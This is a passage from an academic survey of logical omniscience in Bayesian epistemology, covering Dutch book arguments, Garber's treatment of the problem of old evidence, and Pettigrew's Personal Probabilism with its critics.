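The proposal also blocks an argument for the Reflection principle, which requires you to defer to your future credences. More exactly, on the supposition that you will later have credence v in a claim, your present credence in it should be v. Mahtani's example is Delia, who has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She gives 0.2 to the possibility that by 10pm she will be drunk and have credence 0.9. Even supposing that this happens, her present credence that kebabs are healthy stays at 0.7, which seems sensible but violates Reflection.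 The bookmaker offers her three bets:

- Early in the evening, she pays 4p for a ticket that pays 20p if her credence at 10pm is 0.9.
- At the same time, she sells a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for 70p. This sale is off unless her credence at 10pm is 0.9.
- At 10pm, if her credence is 0.9, she buys a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for 90p.

If her credence never reaches 0.9, she loses 4p on the first bet and the others don't apply. If it does, she gains 16p on the first bet and loses 20p on the other two together, so she again loses 4p overall. But under the half-credence interpretation, her credence can reach 0.9 while the sentence reporting it is false. She then loses 4p on the first bet and the second doesn't apply, but she still makes the third. If "kebabs are healthy" is true under the same interpretation, she gains 10p on that bet and finishes 6p ahead.

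*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) blocks the same argument without changing the meaning of any word. The loss is certain only if the bookmaker has infallible access to Delia's credences, and nothing justifies considering only situations where the bookmaker has such access. This objection is closer to Hacking's approach because it depends on what the bookmaker can know.

Mahtani's proposal doesn't protect someone who is ignorant of logic from a sure loss. Peirce's Law is true under every interpretation, so the student with credence 0.8 in it still faces one. The proposal doesn't help with the digit of π either. "The digit is 4" can be false if its words change their meanings, but a bookmaker can get around this by adding a bet on the axioms that settle the digit. Suppose the digit is 4, and a person has credence 1 in the axioms and 0.1 in the digit being 4. The bookmaker sells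 them a ticket on the axioms for $1 and buys a ticket on the digit from them for 10 cents. If each ticket pays $1 when its sentence is true, the person loses at least 90 cents under every interpretation.

| Under the chosen interpretation | Ticket on the axioms, bought at 1.00 | Ticket on the digit, sold at 0.10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms true, "the digit is 4" true | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
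| Axioms false, "the digit is 4" true | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.90 |
| Axioms false, "the digit is 4" false | −1.00 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

The axioms entail that the digit is 4, so no interpretation makes them true and that sentence false. The person loses at least 90 cents under every interpretation.

The proposal is stricter than ordinary probabilism in one respect. First-order logic can express "there are at least two things" with no non-logical words, so the sentence has nothing to reinterpret. A bookmaker who knows that the world contains more than one thing can then take money from anyone who doubts it. Mahtani considers this unwelcome, since such a person is deluded but not incoherent, and suggests that the bookmaker should have no knowledge that rules out any logically possible world.

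The philosopher Joel Pust raises two objections to Mahtani's proposal. The first is that ideal rationality requires more than logic does. Someone who is 60% confident that a ball is red all over and 60% confident that it is green all over seems plainly irrational, but if "green" could mean "round", both sentences could be true and the bets need not lose. The second is that the proposal doesn't even free people like Charlotte from having to be certain of their own credences. Mahtani leaves open the logical form of sentences about credences, and Charlotte escapes the loss only if "credence" is treated as a word like "whale", whose meaning can vary. If its meaning were fixed, like that of "not", she would lose her 20p under every interpretation.

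Mahtani has since become more pessimistic. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* treats the 2015 proposal as one of many readings of "guaranteed loss", with a different set of people open to a Dutch book under each. Mahtani argues that we can choose among the readings only by asking which people already seem irrational to us, and that a Dutch book argument therefore can't persuade anyone who disagrees about that. The objection is less damaging to Hacking's reading than to most, because Pettigrew derives that reading from a general idea about judging people from their own perspective. But someone who thinks of rationality as an ideal for reasoners with unlimited computing power will reject that idea, and no set of bets can show they are wrong.

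## How can a coherent reasoner be unsure whether a theory entails the evidence?

A reasoner can be coherent and still unsure whether a theory entails some evidence if "the theory entails the evidence" is treated as a single sentence in each world, without regard to its logical structure. The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed this in 1983. Like Hacking, he allowed logically impossible worlds, but his aim was to explain how scientists gain confidence in a theory by working out what follows from it.

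### The problem of old evidence

The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun, its perihelion, slowly shifts over time. Newton's theory of gravity could not explain all of this shift. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it, and his confidence in the theory rose.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this should be impossible on the Bayesian account of evidence. On that account, evidence e supports a theory h if P(h | e), the credence in h given e, is higher than P(h). By Bayes' theorem,

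P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

Anyone who already knows about Mercury's orbit has credence 1 in e, and so has credence 1 in e given h. The formula then reduces to P(h | e) = P(h), so the orbit can't support any theory. The same difficulty arises for Copernicus, who argued from observations made over many centuries, and for Newton, who argued from laws that Kepler had already established.

Part of the puzzle is why we still call Mercury's orbit evidence for general relativity when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Eells answers in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that e is evidence for a theory, for a given person, if learning e once raised their confidence in the theory, so the order of discovery can matter. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a theory, and would move to 0.7 on learning e alone, 0.9 on learning f alone and 0.8 on learning both. Then e is evidence for the theory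 if they learn e before f, and evidence against it if they learn e after f.

But Einstein's confidence rose even though he already knew about the orbit. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains that what Einstein learned was that his theory entailed the orbit. A logically omniscient scientist could never make such a discovery, because they would see all the consequences of a new theory as soon as they thought of it and would take them into account in their first credence. (Similarly, an ordinary scientist who designs a theory to fit e gains no confidence from the fit.) So Bayesians can't set logical omniscience aside as a problem only for mathematicians, because it also distorts the Bayesian account of learning from experience.

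### Why not just repair the credences?

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested that probabilities evolve as people think. On his account, someone who discovers that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts their other credences to restore coherence. Garber rejects this approach, partly because it doesn't determine the person's new credence in h. Suppose they have credence 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e". After the discovery the two must be equal, but both could be 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so credence in h may fall, stay the same or rise.

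The approach also requires separate rules for learning facts and learning logic. Worse, it doesn't solve the problem of old evidence. If e is already certain, P(e | h) is 1 before the discovery that h entails e, so it needs no adjustment and confidence in h stays the same.

Garber wants people to learn an entailment as they learn anything else, by changing their credence in h from P(h) to P(h | h entails e). But ordinary coherence requires "h entails e" to have credence 1 whenever it is true, so learning it would leave their credence in h unchanged.

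### Entailment as an atomic sentence

Garber's solution begins with a choice of language. He says Bayesians can be seen as building either a scientific robot, with a language rich enough for every hypothesis and all of mathematics, or a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. Garber prefers the calculator, partly because it is closer to how statisticians work and partly because he doubts that any single language could express everything.

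For Einstein's problem, the calculator needs three atomic sentences: h, e, and "h entails e". The scientist knows what the third one means, but the calculator treats it as a single unit without internal structure. The possible worlds are all eight ways of marking the three sentences true or false, so "h entails e" is false in half of them, even if h does entail e. A reasoner can therefore give it any credence and still be coherent over these worlds.

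Garber then adds a condition so that the sentence behaves more like an entailment. He calls it (K*):

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

This builds in modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "A entails B" to B. It gives no weight to any world where A and "A entails B" are true but B is false. This has sensible results. For example, someone who is certain that A entails B must be certain of "if A then B", and someone who learns that A entails two incompatible sentences must drop their credence in A to 0.

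One might expect (K*) to bring omniscience back, but Garber proves that it doesn't. He takes a language with infinitely many atomic sentences, and adds a new atomic sentence "A entails B" for every pair of sentences A and B in the original language. There are coherent credences that satisfy (K*) and leave every one of these new sentences strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. The proof is simple. Whenever A is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, treat "A entails B" as if it were "not A". Then A and "A entails B" are never true together, and both sides of (K*) are 0. (This also shows how little (K*) requires, since "not A" is nothing like an entailment.)

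A further theorem deals with old evidence. It covers cases where e has credence 1, h doesn't rule out e, and e doesn't guarantee h, as far as the small language can tell. For any credences in h and "h entails e" strictly between 0 and 1, there are coherent ways to fill in the rest so that (K*) holds and discovering the entailment raises confidence in h. In Garber's example, a scientist is certain of e and has credence 0.4 in h and 0.4 in "h entails e". Only the four worlds where e is true have any weight:

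| h | h entails e | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | 0.3 |
| T | F | 0.1 |
| F | T | 0.1 |
| F | F | 0.5 |

When the scientist finds that h entails e, only the first and third rows remain. Their weights add up to 0.4, of which 0.3 belongs to the row where h is true, so confidence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Before the discovery, this scientist would sell a $1 ticket on "h entails e" for 40 cents. If h does entail e, someone who has done the calculation can buy the ticket and make 60 cents. This is a Dutch book on the standard argument, because the entailment holds in every logically possible world, but not on Garber's account, because "h entails e" is false in some of the eight worlds and the scientist keeps the 40 cents there.

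### The tautologies that remain

Garber still requires the reasoner to be certain of every tautology in the small language. He replies that this is "a far cry from logical omniscience", which is fair when the language has only three atomic sentences and a truth table has eight rows. But a larger language has tautologies too long for anyone to read.

Eells objects to Garber's choice of which logical truths a reasoner must know. Garber's reasoner must recognize even an enormously complex tautology, yet may doubt that everything red is red, because that sentence has no internal structure in a language whose only logical words are "and", "or" and "not". Garber could add "every" and "some", but the richer language would have its own very complex logical truths, and by Church's theorem no procedure could determine, for every sentence, whether it is one of them.

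The line can also separate sentences with the same form. Suppose a truth table would show that h entails e, but h and e are long compounds whose structure the calculator does not represent. The reasoner may then doubt the entailment. But if A and B have the same structure as h and e, and the calculator does represent it, the reasoner must be certain of "if A then B". It is hard to see why someone would spot the connection in one case and miss it in the other. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this "selective blindness".

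Garber anticipates part of this objection. He distinguishes being certain of "if A then B" from being certain that it is a tautology, and he is willing to add a rule that requires both. He expects the rule to do little harm, since the entailments that interest scientists usually involve more than truth tables. But the rule applies only to structure that the calculator can detect, so it doesn't resolve Eells's example.

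A better defense is that the scientist chooses the language. Someone unsure whether h entails e can enter "h entails e" as an atomic sentence, and give the calculator the structure of anything they have already worked out. The worlds then depend on what the person is unsure of, which makes Garber's approach similar to Hacking's. Garber had hoped to avoid this, because he thought Hacking's approach had too little mathematical structure and relied on the difficult notion of knowledge. Yet he also tells us to allow for the falsehood of an atomic sentence only "insofar as we are uncertain" about it.

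### Does the sentence really mean "entails"?

Garber admits that (K*) would also hold if "A entails B" meant simply "A and B". Van Fraassen (1988) argues in *The problem of old evidence* that this is a serious weakness. A stubborn Bayesian could have insisted that Einstein must have learned something that raised his confidence, given it a name, and proved the same theorems about it. Garber's advance was to say what Einstein learned, so he needs to show that the sentence in his language expresses entailment.

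Van Fraassen thinks that "A entails B" should at least obey some form of conditional proof, the rule that we show A entails B by supposing A and deriving B. In his probabilistic version, a person must be certain that A entails B if they would never give any credence to A being true without B, whatever they learned. He proves that, with this rule added, "A entails B" can't be distinguished from "it is not the case that A is true and B is false". This brings back Glymour's problem. Learning never raises a credence of 0, so someone who is certain of e will never give any credence to h being true without e. They must therefore be certain that h entails e before doing any calculation.

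The rule seems too strong for entailment. Someone who is certain of Mercury's orbit, and will remain so, need not think that every theory of acupuncture entails it. Garber rejects a similar rule that anyone certain of "if A then B" must be certain that A entails B. A person might be certain of "if A then B" only because they are certain that A is false.

A more plausible rule would also consider what people would believe if they did not know e, but van Fraassen doubts that anyone can say what that is. If physicists in 1915 had not known about Mercury's orbit, the science of the previous century, and perhaps its politics and economics, would have been very different. It is unclear whether those physicists could still have understood Einstein's theory.

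Van Fraassen does show that the credences alone don't make the sentence mean "entails". Garber can accept this, because he lets the scientist who uses the calculator supply the meaning. In betting terms, a ticket on "h entails e" is a bet on entailment because people settle it by looking for a derivation.

### When should confidence rise?

Garber's theorem shows that discovering an entailment can raise confidence in h, but not that it must. With the same starting credences of 0.4, 1 and 0.4, the discovery would have reduced confidence in h to 0 if the weights in the table had been 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and raised it to 1 if they had been 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6.

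Discovering that h entails e raises the scientist's confidence in h exactly when the scientist thinks h is more likely to entail e if h is true than if h is false. In Garber's example, the two probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. A fact of logic can be more likely if a physical theory is true because someone who knows e also knows that a true theory can't have consequences that conflict with e, whereas a false theory may well get the orbit wrong.

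In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey gives the example of Newton, who expected his theory to explain the tides if it was true, but probably not if it was false. An entailment can also count against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture implied the correct value for the effect of gravity on the color of light, Jeffrey would suspect that it implied everything and was therefore inconsistent.

Jeffrey looked for conditions under which confidence must rise. Let S be the claim that h implies something definite about the tides, and T the claim that it implies the truth about them. Suppose you think that h might imply something false about the tides, and that learning S would not make you less confident in h. Then learning T must make you more confident. A true theory has no false consequences, so P(h and S) = P(h and T). But T is less likely than S, so dividing by P(T) gives a larger result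 than dividing by P(S). Hence

P(h | T) > P(h | S) ≥ P(h).

The assumption about S is the weak point. Suppose a physicist who is certain of e has credence 0.6 in h, but has no idea whether h entails e or "not e", and gives each a credence of 0.2. If h entails "not e", then h is false. So if the physicist learned only S, that h entails one or the other, their credence in h would fall to at most 0.5. Eells concludes that Jeffrey's theorem excludes an important class of cases. Yet learning that h entails e could still raise this physicist's confidence in h. If they give "h is true and entails e" a credence of 0.18, learning S would lower their credence in h to 0.18/0.4 = 0.45, but learning that h entails e would raise it to 0.18/0.2 = 0.9.

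Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, raises a more basic objection. A theory that makes definite claims about the tides is more worth investigating than one that doesn't, but making such claims is no reason to believe it, because they also give it more ways to be wrong. In 1992, the philosopher John Earman proposed a different assumption, that h is more likely if it entails e than if it entails neither e nor "not e". Sprenger thinks this is too close to the conclusion Earman wants to prove.

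Eells doubts there is any general guarantee that discovering that a theory entails the evidence supports the theory. Whether the discovery should raise our confidence depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else we believe. Bayesians have no formula for determining in advance which ordinary observations support which theories, so it seems unreasonable to demand one for logical discoveries.

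### Explanations that fall short of entailment

Many theories explain known facts without strictly entailing them. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "h entails e" with "h adequately explains e", and added a similar sentence about h's leading competitor. They make four assumptions about confidence in h:

- If the competitor doesn't explain e, h is more likely if it explains e than if it doesn't.
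- If the competitor does explain e, h is again more likely if it explains e than if it doesn't.
- h is more likely if it alone explains e than if only the competitor does.
- h is at least as likely if both explain e as if neither does.

Together these imply that h is more likely if it explains e than if it doesn't, however likely the competitor is to explain e. So learning that h explains e raises confidence in h.

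Sprenger's own solution uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know the full record of observations. He thinks scientists routinely make such judgments, for example when they review a paper and ask how likely its data would be if its theory were false. His main assumption is that if a theory h is false, whether h entails the evidence e has no bearing on how likely e is. Suppose we know that Steven has canceled his ski trip. If he tells us he would have bought a new jacket had he gone, we have no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy one.

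Suppose the imagined scientist has credence 0.4 in h and 0.4 in R, and thinks that neither bears on the other. The probability of e is 1 if h is true and entails it, 0.2 if h is true but doesn't entail it, and 0.1 if h is false. Before the scientist knows whether R is true, the probability of e given h is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. By Bayes' theorem, learning e raises the scientist's credence in h to about 0.78. If the scientist learns R as well, e becomes certain given h, and the credence in h rises to about 0.87. Learning R without e would have left the credence in h at 0.4, so R raises it here only by making e stronger evidence for h.

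This approach still needs a way to choose the imagined scientist's credences, and van Fraassen's doubts about imaginary histories apply to it. Sprenger answers that we don't need to reconstruct a history, because many theories directly specify how likely an observation is.

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument, but argues that these extensions fail when the explanation is only probabilistic. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer, and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those rates had already determined how confident they should be that the patient smokes, and the explanation adds nothing. If the rates are new to them, they have new evidence, so there is no problem of old evidence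 to solve.

Kinney also considers a case without such figures, in which two materials are stored together for the first time and the warehouse catches fire. Chemists later develop a theory on which the combination would probably burn. The fire seems to support the theory, but Kinney argues that without a record of similar events, we have no independent reason to accept Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions. None of this affects Einstein's case, since his theory entailed the orbit to within the accuracy of the observations.

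Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose instead that known evidence confirms a theory when we become more confident that only that theory can account for it. Others suggest that minds are fragmented, so a scientist may know e in one context and fail to use it in another.

### Did the orbit itself support the theory?

Howson argues that all solutions like Garber's are mistaken in principle. Once we represent sentences by numbers, whether one entails another is a question of arithmetic, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic could confirm a theory of gravity. Physicists, including Einstein, have nearly always said that the motion of Mercury confirmed general relativity. On Garber's account they were wrong, because the theory was confirmed by the discovery of an entailment.

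Howson's alternative is an older form of Bayesianism, in which probabilities measure how plausible one statement makes another, regardless of what anyone currently believes. Mercury's motion can then support general relativity even though it was already known. Astronomers had found an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, and general relativity predicted 43. The probability of the observations was therefore about 1 given general relativity, and extremely small given Newton's theory. Multiplying the earlier odds on general relativity by the ratio of these two probabilities gives the new odds. If the ratio were a million to one, even odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1,000 to 1.

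This is a good account of how strongly the orbit supports the theory, but the orbit also matters in Garber's account. Learning that h entails e raises the scientist's confidence in h only because the scientist already believes e. If Einstein had been certain that Mercury moved differently, (K*) would have required him to give up his theory on discovering the same entailment.

Howson's theory also keeps logical omniscience. He compares it to deductive logic, which nobody thinks we should weaken just because people can't recognize every logical truth. But Einstein wrote that he had heart palpitations on finding that his theory gave the right figure for Mercury, so he can hardly have been certain of it beforehand. Under Howson's theory, even before Einstein did the calculation, his fair price for a ticket paying $1 if the theory gave that figure would have been $1. Garber's theory allows a price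 that reflects what Einstein had worked out so far.

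## What does coherence require when only ruled-out possibilities are excluded?

Coherence requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments they have not yet ruled out. Pettigrew calls this norm Personal Probabilism and presents it as a general version of Hacking's idea. The norm becomes stricter as a person rules out more assignments. Someone who has noticed nothing about how the sentences they have credences in are related may have any credences.

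### Which worlds count?

Accepting a Dutch book is a fault because the person could have declined every bet and been better off in every world. Pettigrew takes "every world" to mean every personally possible world, that is, every world that the person has not ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental process.

If you see a goat in front of you, you rule out every world without one. If you hear that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup, you rule out the worlds where England won it, provided you have already ruled out worlds with two winners. Pettigrew avoids Hacking's appeal to knowledge because some philosophers doubt that people have all-or-nothing states such as knowledge and belief as well as credences.

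De Finetti's theorem works for any set of worlds, so Pettigrew can apply it to the worlds still open to a person. If the person's credences are not a weighted average of those worlds, a bookmaker can offer bets that lose the person money in all of them.

### Three sentences

In Pettigrew's example, a person has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but the person hasn't yet paid attention to its form. They later notice the form, and then realize that A and B can't both be true.

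| A | B | C | At first | After noticing C's form | After seeing that A excludes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | open | open | ruled out |
| T | T | F | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| T | F | T | open | open | open |
| T | F | F | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| F | T | T | open | open | open |
| F | T | F | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| F | F | T | open | ruled out | ruled out |
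| F | F | F | open | open | open |

At first all eight worlds are open and any credences are coherent. Suppose the person has credence 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in C. These credences are coherent because the person has not ruled out that A is true and C is false.

Once they notice that C is "A or B", four worlds remain. Call the weights of these worlds p, q, r and s, in the order of the table. Then

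- c(A) = p + q
- c(B) = p + r
- c(C) = p + q + r

It follows that q = c(C) − c(B), r = c(C) − c(A) and p = c(A) + c(B) − c(C). No weight can be negative, so the credence in C must be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. Any credences within these limits are coherent, because the same formulas give the weights. A credence of 0.5 in C is now too low, but any credence from 0.6 to 0.9 is coherent.

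Once the person sees that A and B are incompatible, p must be 0, so their credence in C must equal the sum of their credences in A and B. If they had settled on 0.7 for C and now leave all three credences unchanged, a bookmaker can make a sure 20 cents from them.

### Two ways to learn logic

Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of logical learning. In one, a person becomes certain of a sentence they already had a credence in, as when a logic tutor tells a student that Peirce's Law is a tautology. In the other, a person rules out worlds directly, without becoming certain of any sentence they had considered. Noticing the form of C is an example of the second kind, because the person had no credence in the sentence "C is the disjunction of A and B".

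Garber's account of old evidence shows why direct removal isn't enough. Suppose a physicist has credences only in a theory h and some evidence e, and then discovers that h entails e. Removing the world where h is true and e is false captures only the fact that h is not true without e, which is weaker than entailment. And if the physicist is already certain of e, that world has no weight, so removing it changes nothing. The physicist therefore needs Garber's extra sentence, "h entails e".

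Suppose someone has credences in h, e and "h entails e", but does not yet understand how the third sentence is related to the other two. To understand it, they must at least remove the world where h and "h entails e" are true and e is false. None of the three sentences is false in that world and true in all the others, so becoming certain of one of them would not remove only that world. We could add a fourth sentence that denies this combination. But this would add new worlds, and the person would first have to learn what the fourth sentence means, so at some point they must remove a world without becoming certain of a sentence.

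### How should credences change?

When a person becomes certain of a sentence they already had a credence in, the usual Bayesian rule applies. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, give an example of the betting argument for this rule. A person has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E", so on learning E they should have credence 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in X. They plan to have 0.4 instead. The bookmaker offers three bets:

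- Now, the person pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if X and E are both true.
- Also now, they pay 8 cents for a ticket that pays 40 cents if E is false.
- Later, if they have become certain of E, they sell a $1 ticket on X for 40 cents.

If E is false and the third bet never happens, they get back 40 of the 48 cents they paid. If they learn that E is true, they get 40 cents from the third bet and the payouts on the two $1 tickets cancel. They lose 8 cents in both cases.

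When a person removes worlds directly, Pettigrew's rule is called superconditionalization. The person assigns the open worlds weights that produce their present credences, gives the removed worlds weight 0, and scales up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. Suppose someone knows that C is "A or B" and is about to find out whether A and B are both true. Their credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C.

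| A | B | C | Weight before | Weight if they learn that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | 2/12 | 0 |
| T | F | T | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| F | T | T | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| F | F | F | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If they learn that A and B are not both true, their credences should become 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10. If they learn that both are true, all three should be 1. Pettigrew proves that a person whose plans don't fit this rule is open to a sure loss from bets made before and after learning.

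His proof has a gap because it covers only worlds that fit what the person thinks they have learned. In the example with three bets, if E and X are both false but the person becomes certain of E, the second ticket pays 40 cents, they keep the 40 cents from the third bet, and they finish 32 cents ahead. The philosopher Michael Rescorla had closed this gap for ordinary learning by having the bookmaker cancel the third bet if E is false. Staffel and De Bona close it for personally possible worlds in general. They show that a person is open to a sure loss unless their present credences are a weighted average of the credences they might later adopt. In the table's example, the weights are 1/6 for learning that A and B are both true and 5/6 for learning that they are not. If the person also plans to be certain of whatever they learn, superconditionalization follows, even if what they learn is false.

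The rule can still leave a lot undecided. In the last example, the credences determine the weights, but they don't for the person with credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 who has not yet noticed the form of C. Many sets of weights on the eight worlds produce that person's credences, including the following two.

| A | B | C | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | 0 | 0.3 |
| T | F | T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
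| T | F | F | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| F | T | T | 0.3 | 0 |
| F | F | T | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Other worlds | | | 0 | 0 |

When the person notices that C is "A or B", only the second and fourth rows remain possible. Their credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 with the first set of weights, and rises to 1 with the second. Other weights give every value in between, and none of these plans leads to a sure loss. Garber had objected that Good's approach did not determine a person's new credence in a theory, and Pettigrew's rule has a similar weakness. The rule works well for someone who has a view about how likely the combinations of sentences are, but a person with credences in only three sentences may have no such view.

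### Accuracy and rival logics

Another popular argument for probabilism concerns accuracy instead of money. If credences break the probability axioms, some other credences are closer to the truth in every logically possible world. For example, credences of 0.55 in both A and "A or B" are closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.5 in all three such worlds, measured by the sum of squared errors. But if we add a world where A is true and "A or B" is false, 0.6 and 0.5 are closer there, with a sum of 0.41 instead of 0.505. The accuracy argument therefore also supports only Personal Probabilism if W contains the personally possible worlds.

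The philosopher Robbie Williams had already weakened the accuracy argument in this way for people who are unsure which logic is correct. His *Rational Illogicality* considers the sentence L, "L is not true". If L is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Suppose Ada concludes that we should give up classical logic and reject "L or not L", while Beth remains certain of "L or not L" and blames an assumption about truth. If you find both views plausible, a credence of 0.5 in "L or not L" seems reasonable, but on the standard theory it is irrational whichever view is right.

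Williams's norm, doxastic probabilism, requires credences to be a weighted average over the worlds that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. Pettigrew's norm has the same mathematical form. The main difference is that Williams decides which worlds to include by what the person takes to be possible, whereas Pettigrew excludes the worlds that the person's experience and reasoning have eliminated. Pettigrew is also mainly interested in people who are certain of classical logic but don't know everything that follows from it.

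Williams argues that coherence requires more than rules that apply only when a person recognizes a logical fact. Sally has read some supposed counterexamples to modus ponens and is 80% confident in it. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but has credence 0.5 in C. She does not recognize that C follows, so a rule about recognized consequences does not apply to her. Yet C is true in every open world where modus ponens holds, and these worlds have total weight 0.8, so her credence in C should be at least 0.8. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling her $1 tickets on modus ponens, A and "if A then C" for $2.80 and buying a $1 ticket on C from her for 50 cents. Her net payment is $2.30, and she can get back at most $2 in any world she has left open.

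### Can anyone break the norm?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that nobody could clearly violate a norm like Williams's. Suppose someone's credences for tomorrow are 0.5 in rain, 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in "rain or snow". This looks incoherent if the person thinks it can't both rain and snow. But we can always say they think it might do both, and a weight of 0.25 on each of the four combinations of rain and snow produces their credences. Dogramaci thinks we should never call someone irrational when we could avoid it just by adding a possibility. A student who follows a correct proof, accepts the premises and still doubts the conclusion can be excused in the same way.

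Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has at most shown that there is no sentence everyone must be certain of. It doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. Pettigrew has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and has checked it with truth tables, so he has ruled out every world where it is false. The norm therefore requires him to be certain of it. He could still fail to be certain, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. If ruling out those worlds one day failed to affect his credence and left it at 0.5, he would violate the norm.

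This reply works if we can tell what a person has ruled out without relying on their credences alone, and we often can. If a student writes T in all four rows of the truth table for Peirce's Law, says it is a tautology and then sells a ticket on it for 80 cents, the natural explanation is that the student made a mistake, not that they still think the law could be false.

Staffel and De Bona add that excuses are harder to find when credences change over time. Suppose the person in the weather example learns only that it is snowing. "Rain or snow" was false in worlds with a total weight of 0.25, and snow was true in worlds with a total weight of 0.5. At least half of the weight on snow was therefore on worlds where "rain or snow" was true, so the new credence in "rain or snow" must be at least 0.5. Adding more worlds, however strange, cannot excuse a new credence of 0.25. We would have to change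 our account of what the person first believed or of what they learned.

The objection is harder for Williams to answer, because his worlds depend directly on what a person thinks might be true. In comments that Dogramaci reports, Williams suggested that the logic a person accepts could settle which worlds are open to them, whatever they say at the moment. But then anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident in the axioms of arithmetic must be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, even if they have never seen a proof. Williams acknowledges that he must either leave the worlds unconstrained and risk an empty norm, or constrain them and give up explaining how doubt about difficult theorems can be reasonable.

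### What a person is in a position to know

Dogramaci prefers to develop Hacking's original axioms, with two changes. The axioms apply only to sentences that the person has considered or ought to have considered, and they depend on what the person is in a position to know rather than what they actually know. Otherwise people could escape the axioms by refusing to believe things. On this view, a person is in a position to know whatever follows by a simple step from what they already know, but not a remote theorem whose proof they haven't seen.

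The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but has not concluded that she is in danger. On Pettigrew's account she may be coherent, since she has not yet ruled out being safe, though he can still criticize her for failing to think. Dogramaci says that her credences are irrational, because the conclusion is one simple step away and she ought to care about it. Dogramaci's description of Kelly seems better, but the Dutch book argument doesn't support it unless we also exclude the worlds she could easily have ruled out, and Dogramaci does not define which steps are simple.

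Dogramaci also thinks that rules about credences at a single time are incomplete. If a student becomes certain of Peirce's Law by guessing, the new credence is the one the axioms of probability require, but the student has no good reason for it. Dogramaci's rules therefore require people to adopt credences on the basis of particular evidence. For instance, someone who considers a proof that lets them know a theorem should become certain of it because of that proof. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (2018), Dogramaci holds that credences are rational because they result from reasoning that follows good rules.

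### What does it take to rule something out?

Pettigrew mostly leaves open what it means to rule out a world. If it only meant giving the world no credence, Dogramaci's objection would succeed. If it meant having good enough reason to dismiss the world, we would need to know what counts as a good enough reason in logic, which is a large part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

Pettigrew sketches a third definition, which avoids this circle. Each mental process ends by leaving some set of worlds open, and a process is reliable if this set tends to include the actual world. A person rules out a world when a reliable process doesn't leave it open. But reliable processes sometimes go wrong. Staffel and De Bona describe Bob, who calculates whether a tree can support a swing for his children. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes a mistake and wrongly concludes that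 it can. If the process is "doing arithmetic", it is reliable and Bob has ruled out the actual world, but if it is "doing arithmetic with this mistake", it is unreliable and he has ruled out nothing. Applying the definition requires a way to choose between these descriptions.

One response is that Bob should update on his result, because it is all he has to go on. Another is to keep Pettigrew's rules but judge separately whether Bob was entitled to his result. Staffel and De Bona consider both reasonable. The second fits ordinary judgments about careless mistakes better, but it makes Personal Probabilism only part of a theory of rational belief. Staffel and De Bona also take seriously a third view, that Bayesian models describe what a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person has worked it out. On this view, the models are unsuited to studying logical learning.

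In *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, Dethier explains why the formal arguments can't settle whether coherence requires logical omniscience. Evidence determines which possibilities are ruled out, and someone could hold that it excludes everything logically inconsistent with it before anyone does any reasoning. The accuracy argument would then lead back to ordinary probabilism, including logical omniscience. Dethier rejects this view of evidence, but his reasons don't come from the accuracy argument, which can't begin until a set of worlds has been chosen. The Dutch book argument also depends on the choice of worlds, so it can't settle the question either.

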